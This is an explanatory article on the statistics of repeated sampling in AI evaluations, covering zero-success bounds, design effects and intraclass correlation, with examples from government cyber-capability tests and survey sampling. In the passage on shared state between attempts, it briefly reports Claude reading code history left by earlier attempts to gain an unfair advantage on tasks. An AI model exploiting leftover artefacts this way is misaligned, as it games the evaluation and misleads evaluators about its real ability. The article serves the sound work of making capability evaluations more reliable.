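# Design effects and intraclass correlation in repeated sampling of AI evaluation tasks

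## What is counted when a model gets many attempts at each task?

Repeated sampling means running one model many times on each problem in a test suite and scoring every run. Evaluators rely on it most when they test AI agents, which are language models that work through long problems with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Runs on the same problem tend to have the same outcome, so a thousand runs on twenty problems give less information about a model's general ability than single runs on a thousand different problems. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview people street by street. Neighbours resemble each other, so ten interviews in one street give less information about a country than ten spread across it. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a cluster are, and the design effect measures how much that similarity reduces the precision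 of an estimate.

The numbers matter most when a model never succeeds. A developer arguing that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack relies mostly on failed runs, and the strength of that argument depends on how many independent pieces of evidence those runs provide.

### Tasks and attempts

A task is one problem or environment in a suite. An attempt is one independent run of the model on a task, ending in a pass or a fail. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps across many machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the whole network as one task with five independent runs, or five attempts. The 32 steps are neither tasks nor attempts.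 They form a chain, so a model that gets stuck early can't show what it would have done on the later steps.

Attempts are "independent" here if each starts from the beginning, with nothing carried over from the previous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred hostile prompts, adapting each to the reply before it. Together, the hundred prompts count as one trial.

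Evaluators repeat attempts because a model's output on the same task can vary. A language model normally picks each word by a random draw from a set of probabilities, and on a long task one different word near the start can lead it to take a completely different approach. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At zero they should in theory stop being random, but in practice the outputs still vary. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and these small errors accumulate through the model's calculations. The answer can then depend on the hardware, the software, and even which other requests the machine processed in the same batch.

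One run is therefore one draw, and evaluators want to know the per-task success probability behind it, p_i, which is the chance that a fresh attempt at task i succeeds for a fixed model and a fixed setup. The setup is part of the definition because changing it can change p_i even when the model and task stay the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on AISI's six longest small-scale cyber tasks. With a cap on how much text it could process, the model failed at least once on one of the six. Without the cap, it solved that task every time.

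More tasks would be better than more attempts, but tasks are expensive. Somebody has to design each one, build it, check that a solution exists and, ideally, time human experts on it. AISI had timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in that suite and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Full network simulations are scarcer still, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models on just two of them. Models have also outgrown the simpler settings. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that relevant tests now probably need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which makes the tests much more complex and costly to build. Another attempt at an existing task uses little besides computing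 time, so evaluations tend to record many attempts at few tasks.

### The bound after a record of failures

The usual model for such records is the binomial, which also describes coin tosses. It gives the probability of any number of successes in N trials, assuming that the trials are independent and all have the same success probability p.

Kübler and colleagues assume that the N examples in a benchmark are independent draws from a wide population of problems and that the model gets one score on each. The number of correct answers is then binomial, and the measured accuracy has variance p(1 − p)/N. This description is reasonable when each example has one score, but it doesn't cover a second run on the same example.

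When every trial fails, the model comes down to one line. A single trial fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The higher the success rate, the less likely an unbroken run of failures. By convention, statisticians look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and regard anything higher as incompatible with the record. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and solving for p gives

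p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This is the zero-success bound at 95% confidence: the highest success rate still compatible with a record of no successes. It is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower or exactly zero. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes the bound roughly 1 − e^(−3/N), and for large N that is very nearly 3/N. Hence the name "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to the attention of doctors in 1983, in a paper with the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

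Doctors needed the reminder more than once. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that had cost a patient a limb or their life. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or as high as 12 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the short form for N above 30, though it holds up tolerably below that:

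| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% bound | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The row for 520 corresponds to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts that tests whether a model will produce harmful text. Kaur calculates that a perfect score on it would establish a harm rate of at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that produced harmful text on 1 in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time.

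Two reports can give different upper bounds for the same record because one uses a one-sided interval and the other a two-sided interval. The rule of three comes from the one-sided version of the exact Clopper–Pearson limit, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail, so the 3 becomes about 3.7. This difference in convention raises the bound by almost a quarter, which is much smaller than the discrepancy that comes from the choice of N.

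### A thousand attempts or twenty tasks

The example from here on is an imaginary evaluation in which a developer runs a model m = 50 times on each of T = 20 tasks of one kind. All N = Tm = 1,000 attempts fail.

Counting each attempt as a trial gives the naive bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.30%. Counting each task as a trial gives the task-level bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The task-level bound is more than 46 times as large, even though both use the same formula and the same record.

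Suppose the first of two models has the same small success probability on every task of this kind. Both binomial assumptions then hold, and a fiftieth attempt at task 7 is exactly as informative as a first attempt at a new task. The developer therefore really has a thousand trials, and the 0.30% is correct.

The second model solves a tenth of all such tasks every time and the rest never, so its success rate over the whole class is 10%. If the developer picked the 20 tasks at random from a large class, the chance that the model can solve none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. When that happens, all thousand attempts fail, and the last 49 attempts on each task only repeat the result of the first. The naive calculation would put the chance of such a record at 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^-46. From this record, the naive bound would exclude any success rate above 0.30%, even though the model's actual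 rate is 10%.

The second model violates the assumption of a common success probability because its p_i differ from task to task. Its attempts at a given task are still independent in the sense that each starts afresh, but seeing one attempt fail at a randomly chosen task tells us something about how the next attempt at that task will go. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote about n different patients, whereas the developer's record resembles fifty operations on each of twenty patients.

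Counting tasks avoids this problem. If we keep one attempt from each task and discard the other 49, the remaining twenty trials satisfy both assumptions, provided the tasks are a random sample of the class. Each trial has the same success probability, mu, which is the mean of the p_i over that class. But this discards 980 of the 1,000 results, which for a model like the first one is nearly all of the evidence. Real models presumably fall between the two cases. Where they fall depends on how similar the attempts at one task are, and the design effect converts that similarity into an effective number of observations.

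It also depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the claim is only that the model fails at these twenty tasks, the tasks are not a sample from a larger set, and 0.30% is a valid bound on the model's average success rate across them. If the claim is that the model lacks the ability the tasks are meant to test, the twenty are a sample of the many tasks the developer might have built, and the gap between 0.30% and 13.9% matters.

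Published results can fail to separate prompts from responses even when successes do occur. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that for four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a stock refusal. Treated as a binomial count, this gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were bad, so nobody outside the company can compute the rate per response, which is the rate that concerns users. The spread in p_i was large, since the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts and in none of its responses to 324 others.

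### Failure as evidence of inability

A success shows that a model can do a task more conclusively than a failure shows that it can't. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so, and AISI estimates that the job would take a human 20 hours. Correcting for correlation between attempts would not change the finding that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

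The same model did not complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control equipment. AISI did not report the number of attempts. If there had been ten, as on The Last Ones, ten failures would have put p_i for Cooling Tower below 26%, a modest but real finding about that network. As evidence about attacks on industrial systems in general, however, the ten failures would have counted as only one task. The zero-success bound for N = 1 is 95%, and it would have stayed there after a thousand more runs on the same network. AISI also warned against the broader reading, because the model got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections, so its failure does not necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment. More attempts would not have resolved that problem.

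By May, AISI had tested a later checkpoint of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failures therefore did not establish a lasting limit for that model line. They were not necessarily bad luck either, because the two versions may well have had different success probabilities.

Assessing an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability first requires the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and some indication of how alike those attempts were. This information is hard to find. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, only one result gave exact figures for both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. None of the nine documents reported how the trials depended on each other. Without that, a reader who sees a thousand failures on twenty tasks can't tell where the bound falls between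 0.30% and 13.9%.

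## How does correlation within tasks shrink the effective sample size?

Survey offices faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. A purely random sample of a country would scatter interviews over hundreds of villages, and interviewers would spend much of their time and money on travel. Most surveys therefore pick a limited number of districts and interview many people in each, which is cheaper but less precise. Statisticians measure the lost precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a purely random sample of the same size. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit Leslie Kish with coining the term in 1965.

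In *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, Kish, Groves and Krotki (1976) computed design effects for eight surveys from five countries. In the foreword, Maurice Kendall derives the design effect formula from the variance of a sum. His argument also applies to AI evaluations, with tasks in place of districts and attempts in place of interviews.

### The variance of an average

Each attempt scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the measured success rate is the average of all N = Tm scores. The variance of a single score, V, is its average squared distance from the mean, which equals mu(1 − mu) for scores of 0 and 1. If all N attempts were independent, the variance of the measured success rate would be V/N.

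When scores can be correlated, the variance of their sum is the sum of the N separate variances, which is NV, plus the sum of the covariances between all pairs of different attempts, counting each pair twice. A covariance measures how far two scores tend to depart from the mean in the same direction. If both scores have variance V, their covariance equals their correlation times V.

Two attempts at the same task have correlation rho, the intraclass correlation, so their covariance is rho × V. Each of the N attempts shares its task with m − 1 others, which makes N(m − 1) such pairs. Attempts at different tasks have correlation zero and add nothing. The variance of the sum is therefore

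NV + N(m − 1) × rho × V = NV × [1 + (m − 1)rho].

Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average is

(V/N) × [1 + (m − 1)rho].

Independent attempts would have given V/N. The ratio between the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)rho.

In the running example, a thousand attempts form 999,000 ordered pairs, of which only 49,000, less than 5%, are from the same task. If rho is 0.7, those pairs contribute 34,300V to the variance of the sum, while the thousand separate variances contribute only 1,000V. The design effect is therefore 35.3. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the naive calculation understates it by a factor of almost six.

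*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, by Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, makes the same assumptions: every observation has the same variance, and observations have correlation rho within a cluster and none between clusters. A single variance V can apply to every attempt even when some tasks are much harder than others, because V describes an attempt at a task before the developer has drawn it from the class, when every attempt has the same prospects. The assumption of zero correlation between tasks is easier to violate. If five of the twenty tasks depend on the same software flaw, a model that misses it once will probably miss it five times. The formula leaves out those covariances, so it understates the loss of precision.

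### What twenty tasks are worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would give the same variance. It equals the actual number of attempts divided by the design effect:

effective sample size = Tm / (1 + (m − 1)rho).

PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial on estimating prevalence from several survey sites, gives an example with a sample of 250 people and a design effect of 5.56. Those 250 people provide about as much information about prevalence as 45 chosen independently.

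For the developer with twenty tasks, the formula gives these effective sample sizes:

| rho | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 20 | 83.3 | 289.9 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 45.5 | 63.7 | 66.7 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The top and bottom rows show the two extreme models described earlier, one with the same chance of solving every task and one that either always or never solves a given task. All other cases fall between these two.

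Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m gives an effective sample size of T / (rho + (1 − rho)/m). As m grows, (1 − rho)/m approaches zero, so the effective sample size approaches T/rho. At a correlation of 0.7, the effective sample size for twenty tasks stays below 28.6 independent attempts, however many times the developer runs the model on each task.

Going from 5 to 50 attempts on each of the twenty tasks takes 900 additional runs and raises the effective sample size from 26.3 to 28.3. Adding two new tasks with five attempts each takes ten additional runs and raises it from 26.3 to 28.9, more than any number of extra attempts at the original twenty could.

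The match is in variance only, and two distributions of the p_i with the same variance can give different chances that every attempt fails. So the developer can't expect an exact answer from replacing N with 28.3 in the formula for the zero-success bound.

### How much repetition can buy

Rho is also the share of the total variance V that lies between tasks. Between-task variance is therefore rho × V, and within-task variance is (1 − rho) × V. Substituting these into the variance of the average gives

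variance of the average = (1/T) × (between-task variance + within-task variance / m).

More attempts reduce only the second term. With one attempt per task, the bracket contains the whole of V, and with infinitely many it contains only rho × V. The most that repetition can do, then, is divide the single-run variance by

1/rho = 1 + within-task variance / between-task variance.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call this the variance ceiling. For the median model in their tests on programming problems it was 1.34, so unlimited repetition could have narrowed a confidence interval by at most 14%. The interval narrows by a smaller percentage than the variance falls because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance. The ceiling is 1.43 at a correlation of 0.7, which limits the narrowing to 16%, and 3.33 at a correlation of 0.3, which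 limits it to 45%.

Most of the variance reduction from repeating tasks comes from the first few attempts. Two attempts per task remove half of the variance that repetition can remove, five remove 80%, and fifty remove 98%. These fractions equal 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of attempts per task, so they are the same whatever the correlation. The correlation determines the total variance that repetition can remove.

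A design effect is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts per task. At a correlation of 0.7, an evaluation with five attempts per task has a design effect of 3.8, and one with fifty has 35.3, though the model and type of task may be the same. Kish and colleagues had the same difficulty whenever they moved from a whole survey to a subgroup with fewer people in each district. They recommended first converting the design effect into a correlation, which was more "portable" between designs. In one of their illustrations, a sample with 50 people per cluster has a design effect of 5.9, so the correlation is (5.9 − 1)/49, or 0.10. For a subgroup with ten people per cluster, they then predict a design effect of only about 2. An evaluator who wants others to reuse a result should likewise report rho and m, not just the design effect.

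Surveys also tend to have much lower correlations than AI evaluations. Kendall expected survey correlations to fall between 0 and 0.2 in practice. A fertility survey can therefore take dozens of interviews in a district before more interviews add little information, whereas an AI evaluation with a correlation of 0.7 gains little after a handful of attempts at each task.

### More tasks or more attempts

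Suppose first that tasks are free and only attempts cost money. The budget then fixes N, and the variance of the average becomes

between-task variance / T + within-task variance / N.

Only the first term depends on how the developer divides the attempts, and it shrinks as T grows. The best design is therefore to attempt as many tasks as possible once each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, illustrate this with 400 attempts and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. A hundred tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty attempts each. By the same formula, 400 tasks with one attempt each would reduce it by a further 47%. They also point out that when no more tasks are available, more attempts are the only way to reduce the variance.

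For confidence intervals, Mustahsan and colleagues use the naive standard error, which divides by the total number of attempts as if the attempts were independent. They also advise that even five runs per task stabilise an estimate substantially. By their formula, going from one run to five would cut the standard error by 55%, but under the variance split in their own example, the real reduction is about 7%. Under the same split, with ten tasks and forty attempts each, the formula would give a standard error almost six times too small.

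But tasks are not free. Let c_p be the cost of adding a task (the p stands for "problem") and c_g the cost of one attempt (g for "generation"). T tasks with m attempts each cost T(c_p + m × c_g), so a budget C pays for C/(c_p + m × c_g) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula in place of T gives

variance = (1/C) × (c_p + m × c_g) × (between + within/m),

where "between" and "within" stand for the two variances. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them don't depend on m. The other two are m × c_g × between, which rises with m, and c_p × within / m, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

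best m = √[(within/between) × (c_p/c_g)] = √[((1 − rho)/rho) × (c_p/c_g)].

Zhou and colleagues use this rule for AI benchmarks, and survey designers use it to decide how many people to interview per cluster. In an example from Kalton and colleagues, adding a district costs 16 times as much as adding a household, and the correlation within districts is 0.05. The rule then gives 17.4 households per district.

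In *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, Aliaga and Ren (2006) apply the formula to household surveys in developing countries, where a team must visit each new cluster and list its households before interviews can start. In Cambodia, a cluster cost ten times as much as an interview, and the best number was 20 women per cluster. In Togo, the ratio was 52 and the best number was 47. Across 48 surveys, the average correlation was 0.06, for which the formula gives 18 to 20 women per cluster at cost ratios between 20 and 25. For AI tasks with the same cost ratios and a correlation of 0.7, it would give about three attempts per task.

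Agent tasks can have a much higher cost ratio. Suppose that designing, building and checking one task costs $5,000 and that one attempt costs $50 in computing time (both prices are invented). The developer's twenty tasks with fifty attempts each then cost $150,000. The cost ratio is 100, so the formula gives 6.5 attempts per task at a correlation of 0.7 and 15.3 at 0.3. The same $150,000 could have paid for any of these designs:

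| Attempts per task | Tasks | Effective sample size, rho = 0.7 | Effective sample size, rho = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 29 | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| 7 | 28 | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| 15 | 26 | 36.1 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 25 | 35.0 | 74.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.3 | 63.7 |

At a correlation of 0.7, seven attempts at each of 28 tasks give an effective sample size a third larger than fifty attempts at each of twenty. But anything from three to twenty attempts per task comes close to the best, so the developer doesn't need to know the correlation or the prices precisely. Zhou and colleagues found similar tolerance on their benchmark, where five runs per problem would be the best choice if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. Keeping to five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems were ten times more expensive than that, and by 9% if they were ten times cheaper.

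Running each task only once is inefficient in this example because the developer pays $5,000 for a task and learns very little from it. The advice to run everything once therefore depends on having a large stock of existing tasks. It can also hold when attempts are expensive. If a long agent run costs $1,000, the cost ratio drops to 5 and the formula gives 1.5 attempts per task at a correlation of 0.7, or one or two in practice.

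Zhou and colleagues and Kalton and colleagues warn against taking the formula too literally, because it assumes that every task costs the same and every attempt costs the same. It also assumes that money can buy more tasks, which is at least as doubtful in AI evaluations. AISI had only two network simulations for comparing models, and a team that needs results before a model's release may not have time to build a third. For such a team T is fixed, so the formula has nothing to optimise.

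### Other reasons to repeat

One attempt per task gives no information about rho. Suppose a model passes ten of twenty tasks on a single attempt each. It might have a 50% chance on every task, which would make rho 0, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, which would make rho 1. A second attempt at each task separates the two cases, because the two attempts would disagree on about half of the tasks in the first case and on none in the second. With two attempts per task, half the share of tasks with a split result is an unbiased estimate of the within-task variance.

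*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point with a plan to run 880 coding tasks five times each. If the five results for each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score and the other 3,520 runs are unnecessary. But an evaluator who has seen only one run per task can't know whether repeated runs would agree, so the paper proposes using part of the budget for repeats.

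A small pilot can be enough to estimate the correlation. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two or three runs on a random half of their problems and compared the result with the value on the other half. The average error was between 0.09 and 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, and the remaining error came from differences between the two sets of problems. They recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

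Evaluators need rho to plan the next evaluation and to predict the design effect for a different number of attempts. They don't need it to get a confidence interval for the general success rate. They can do that by resampling whole tasks, even with only one run per task, provided the results include both passes and failures.

The other reason to repeat tasks is to find rare successes. Suppose the developer's model has a 2% chance of succeeding on one of the twenty tasks and no chance on the others. That chance adds only 0.1 percentage points to its average success rate, but it may matter a great deal if the task is a serious cyberattack, because an attacker can also try many times. One attempt per task would miss the ability 98% of the time. Fifty attempts would have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 150 would have a 95% chance. At a correlation of 0.7, going from fifty to 150 attempts on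 all twenty tasks would raise the effective sample size only from 28.3 to 28.5.

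## What does intraclass correlation mean when the outcome is pass or fail?

The variance formulas so far work for any kind of score. When every score is 0 or 1, the intraclass correlation measures how much the success probability p_i varies from task to task.

### Where the correlation comes from

Suppose the developer draws a task at random from the class and runs the model on it twice. If the task's success probability is p_i, both attempts succeed with probability p_i², because the attempts are independent once the task is fixed. Before the task is drawn, a given attempt succeeds with probability mu, and both succeed with probability E[p_i²], where E means the average over the class.

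The covariance of two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product of two scores of 0 or 1 equals 1 only if both attempts succeed, so its average is E[p_i²]. Therefore

covariance = E[p_i²] − mu² = Var(p_i).

Dividing by the variance of a single score, mu(1 − mu), gives the correlation:

rho = Var(p_i) / (mu(1 − mu)).

In this derivation, a failure makes a second failure on the same task more likely only because it is evidence that the task is hard. The attempts don't need to influence each other. If the developer already knew p_i, the first result would not help predict the second.

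The derivation fails if attempts share something besides the task, such as a cache, a faulty environment or memory that carries over between attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files or a shortage of computer memory can make several attempts fail together. It also reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the code history left by earlier attempts.

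"Hard" here covers everything about a task that stays the same between attempts, including its builders' mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive set of tools around the model. A task whose grader rejects every correct answer has a p_i of zero, and it affects rho as an impossible task would. Anthropic says that when a frontier model never succeeds at a task in many trials, the usual reason is a broken task. A developer with a thousand failures should therefore rule out a broken task before calculating anything.

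### Two suites with the same average

If every task has the same p_i, the variance of the p_i is zero and so is rho, whether the shared value is 1% or 60%.

If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, every p_i is 0 or 1, so p_i² = p_i. Then E[p_i²] equals mu, the variance of the p_i is mu − mu², and rho is 1. This would be true of any model with deterministic output, provided it passed some tasks in the suite and failed others. Zhou and colleagues point out that within-task variance shrinks towards zero as the temperature approaches zero, so their measurements, taken at a temperature of 0.3, may not hold at the higher temperatures other evaluators use.

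Between these extremes, the average success rate alone doesn't determine rho. Consider two large suites on which a model averages 5%. In the all-or-nothing suite, it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In the long-shot suite, it solves half of the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other half. The developer draws twenty tasks at random from one of the suites and makes fifty attempts at each:

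| | All-or-nothing suite | Long-shot suite |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 5% | 5% |
| Variance of the p_i | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| rho | 1 | 0.053 |
| Chance that a second attempt succeeds if the first did | 100% | 10% |
| Effective sample size | 20 | 279 |
| Chance that all 1,000 attempts fail | 36% | about 1 in a million |

One success on a task in the all-or-nothing suite shows the developer that the model has mastered that task, whereas in the long-shot suite it shows only that the task is in the half where the model has a chance of passing.

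This suggests a more intuitive way to read rho. The chance of a second success after a first is E[p_i²]/mu, which works out as

chance of a second success = mu + rho(1 − mu).

Before the first attempt, the forecast probability of success on any attempt at the task is mu. A success raises the forecast for the next attempt, and rho is that increase divided by the largest possible increase, 1 − mu. In the long-shot suite, the forecast rises from 5% to 10%, which is 5 of the 95 percentage points available, so rho is 0.053.

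### The beta-binomial model

Success probabilities in a real suite would rarely take just two values. The beta-binomial model lets them take any value between 0 and 1. Each p_i comes from a beta distribution, and attempts at the task are then independent. A beta distribution has two positive parameters, alpha and beta, and its density at p is proportional to

p^(alpha − 1) × (1 − p)^(beta − 1).

Its mean is mu = alpha/(alpha + beta). If the developer sees one success on a task, the updated distribution for that task's p_i is again a beta distribution, with alpha + 1 in place of alpha. The chance of a second success is therefore (alpha + 1)/(alpha + beta + 1). Setting this equal to mu + rho(1 − mu) and solving for rho gives

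rho = 1/(alpha + beta + 1).

The ratio of the parameters determines the average, and their sum determines how tightly the p_i cluster around it. A rho of 0.05 corresponds to a sum of 19, and a rho of 0.7 to 0.43.

If both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, so the model nearly always solves some tasks, nearly always fails others, and has few tasks in between. If both parameters are above 1, the curve has a single peak, and most tasks are of similar difficulty. Rho is always above one third for a U-shape and below one third for a single peak. When the average is low, the curve can also start high at zero and fall from there. With an average of 5%, the curve has a single peak if rho is below about 0.048, falls throughout if rho is between about 0.048 and 0.49, and is U-shaped if rho is higher.

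When Zhou and colleagues fitted the model to their programming problems, both parameters were below 1 for all sixteen AI models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they were 0.17 and 0.11. The raw results had the same pattern. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Evaluators can also use a beta distribution for the variation that remains after accounting for difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek start from a Rasch model, which predicts each result from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding a beta-binomial component with one extra parameter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty.

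A hidden success probability doesn't have to follow a beta distribution. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) assume only that the series of attempts could in principle continue forever and that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, the results then have the same probabilities as if somebody had first drawn a hidden success rate and then made independent attempts at that rate.

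This also means that an evaluator can't always tell from pass/fail results whether attempts influenced one another. For example, suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn that starts with alpha red balls and beta black ones, each time putting it back with another of the same colour. Each draw changes the odds for the next, yet with red as a pass and black as a failure, every sequence has the same probability as it does under the beta-binomial model. To find out whether attempts were independent, an evaluator has to check how they were run.

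### The same correlation with different tails

Fixing mu and rho still leaves the distribution of the p_i open. The long-shot suite has an average of 5% and a rho of 1/19. A beta distribution with alpha = 0.9 and beta = 17.1 has the same two values. So does a suite in which the model solves one task in 82 half of the time and every other task 4.4% of the time. The three differ most in their tails, that is, in how many tasks the model solves often and how many it almost never solves:

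| Distribution of the p_i | Tasks solved at least half of the time | Chance that 50 attempts at a random task all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 10%, half at zero | none | 50% |
| Beta distribution | about 1 in 190,000 | 29% |
| One in 82 at 50%, the rest at 4.4% | 1 in 82 | 10% |

All three suites have the same design effect, so the measured success rate would be equally precise on each. But a run of fifty failures is five times as likely on the long-shot suite as on the suite with one task in 82 at 50%. Bay and Yearick explain that the chance of never succeeding depends on the whole distribution of the p_i, and especially on the tasks the model rarely solves. They also prove that any spread in the p_i makes a run of failures more likely than for independent attempts with the same average. Here, fifty independent attempts at 5% would all fail 7.7% of the time.

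A zero-success bound based on the beta-binomial model therefore depends on the shape that the model assumes, as well as on mu and rho.

### A ceiling set by the best-solved task

Although mu and rho don't fix the distribution, they do limit it. Suppose that no task in the class has a p_i above some value c. Then p_i² is at most c × p_i for every task, so E[p_i²] is at most c × mu. Subtracting mu² gives

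Var(p_i) ≤ c × mu − mu² = mu(c − mu),

and dividing both sides by mu(1 − mu) gives

rho ≤ (c − mu)/(1 − mu).

The right-hand side is never larger than c, because c is at most 1 and so c − mu is at most c − c × mu. The correlation therefore can't exceed the highest success probability on any task. It equals the right-hand side only if every p_i is either 0 or c, as in the long-shot suite, where it is (0.10 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.053.

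This matters most when a model almost never succeeds. Suppose a model's average success rate is 0.1% and rho is 0.7. Rearranging the inequality gives c ≥ mu + rho(1 − mu), so the class must include at least one task that the model solves at least 70% of the time. At most one task in 700 can be like that, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1%. A random sample of twenty tasks would therefore have less than a 3% chance of including one.

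When the average pass rate is near zero, a high intraclass correlation means that the model reliably solves a few tasks and almost never solves the rest. For a class of serious cyberattacks, this would be very different from a small chance of success on every task. An evaluator who takes a correlation of 0.7 from a benchmark where the model passes half of the tasks, and applies it to a suite where it passes almost none, is assuming that the suite contains a few tasks the model reliably solves.

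In the running example, if the developer had good reason to believe that the model's success rate was at most 10% on every task in the class, that ceiling would keep rho at or below 0.1. With fifty attempts per task, the design effect would then be at most 5.9, and the thousand attempts would be equivalent to at least 169 independent ones.

But the thousand failures can't provide that reason. Fifty failures at a task put its p_i below 5.8% at 95% confidence, but rho describes the whole class, which may include tasks the model always solves. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks in the class and always fails the rest has a rho of 1, and it would still produce this record about 12% of the time. This is partly why rho is hard to estimate from a record of failures.

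A low rho also doesn't show that every task is beyond the model. In the suite where one task in 82 has a 50% success rate, rho is only 0.053.

### Probability and log-odds

For pass/fail data, statistical software often reports a different intraclass correlation that can be many times larger. It comes from a mixed logistic model, which describes each task by its log-odds instead of its success probability p. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a 90% chance gives odds of 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that the tasks' log-odds follow a normal distribution with variance sigma².

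One can picture each attempt as producing a continuous score that nobody observes, with a pass whenever the score is above a threshold. In this picture, the run-to-run noise in the score has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, where π is the ordinary mathematical constant. Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, give the resulting correlation as

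rho on the log-odds scale = sigma² / (sigma² + π²/3).

The intraclass correlation on the latent scale is the correlation between two hidden scores. The design effect depends instead on the correlation between two observed results, each 0 or 1. The two correlations can be close when a model passes about half of its attempts, but the gap between them grows as successes become rare.

For example, suppose half of the tasks in a suite are easy and half are hard. A strong model solves 90% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% at hard ones. A weak model has odds a thousand times lower on every task. For simplicity, the log-odds here take two values instead of following a normal distribution:

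| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 0.89% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 0.011% |
| Average | 50% | 0.45% |
| rho on the log-odds scale | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| rho on the probability scale | 0.64 | 0.0043 |
| Design effect for 50 attempts per task | 32.4 | 1.2 |

Dividing every task's odds by a thousand lowers all the log-odds by the same amount, so their variance doesn't change and the log-odds correlation is the same for both models. But the weak model's probabilities are all close to zero, at most 0.89%, so its correlation on the probability scale can't exceed 0.0089. Putting the log-odds correlation of 0.59 into the design effect formula would give 30.1 instead of 1.2, and a thousand attempts would seem equivalent to about 33 independent ones instead of about 825.

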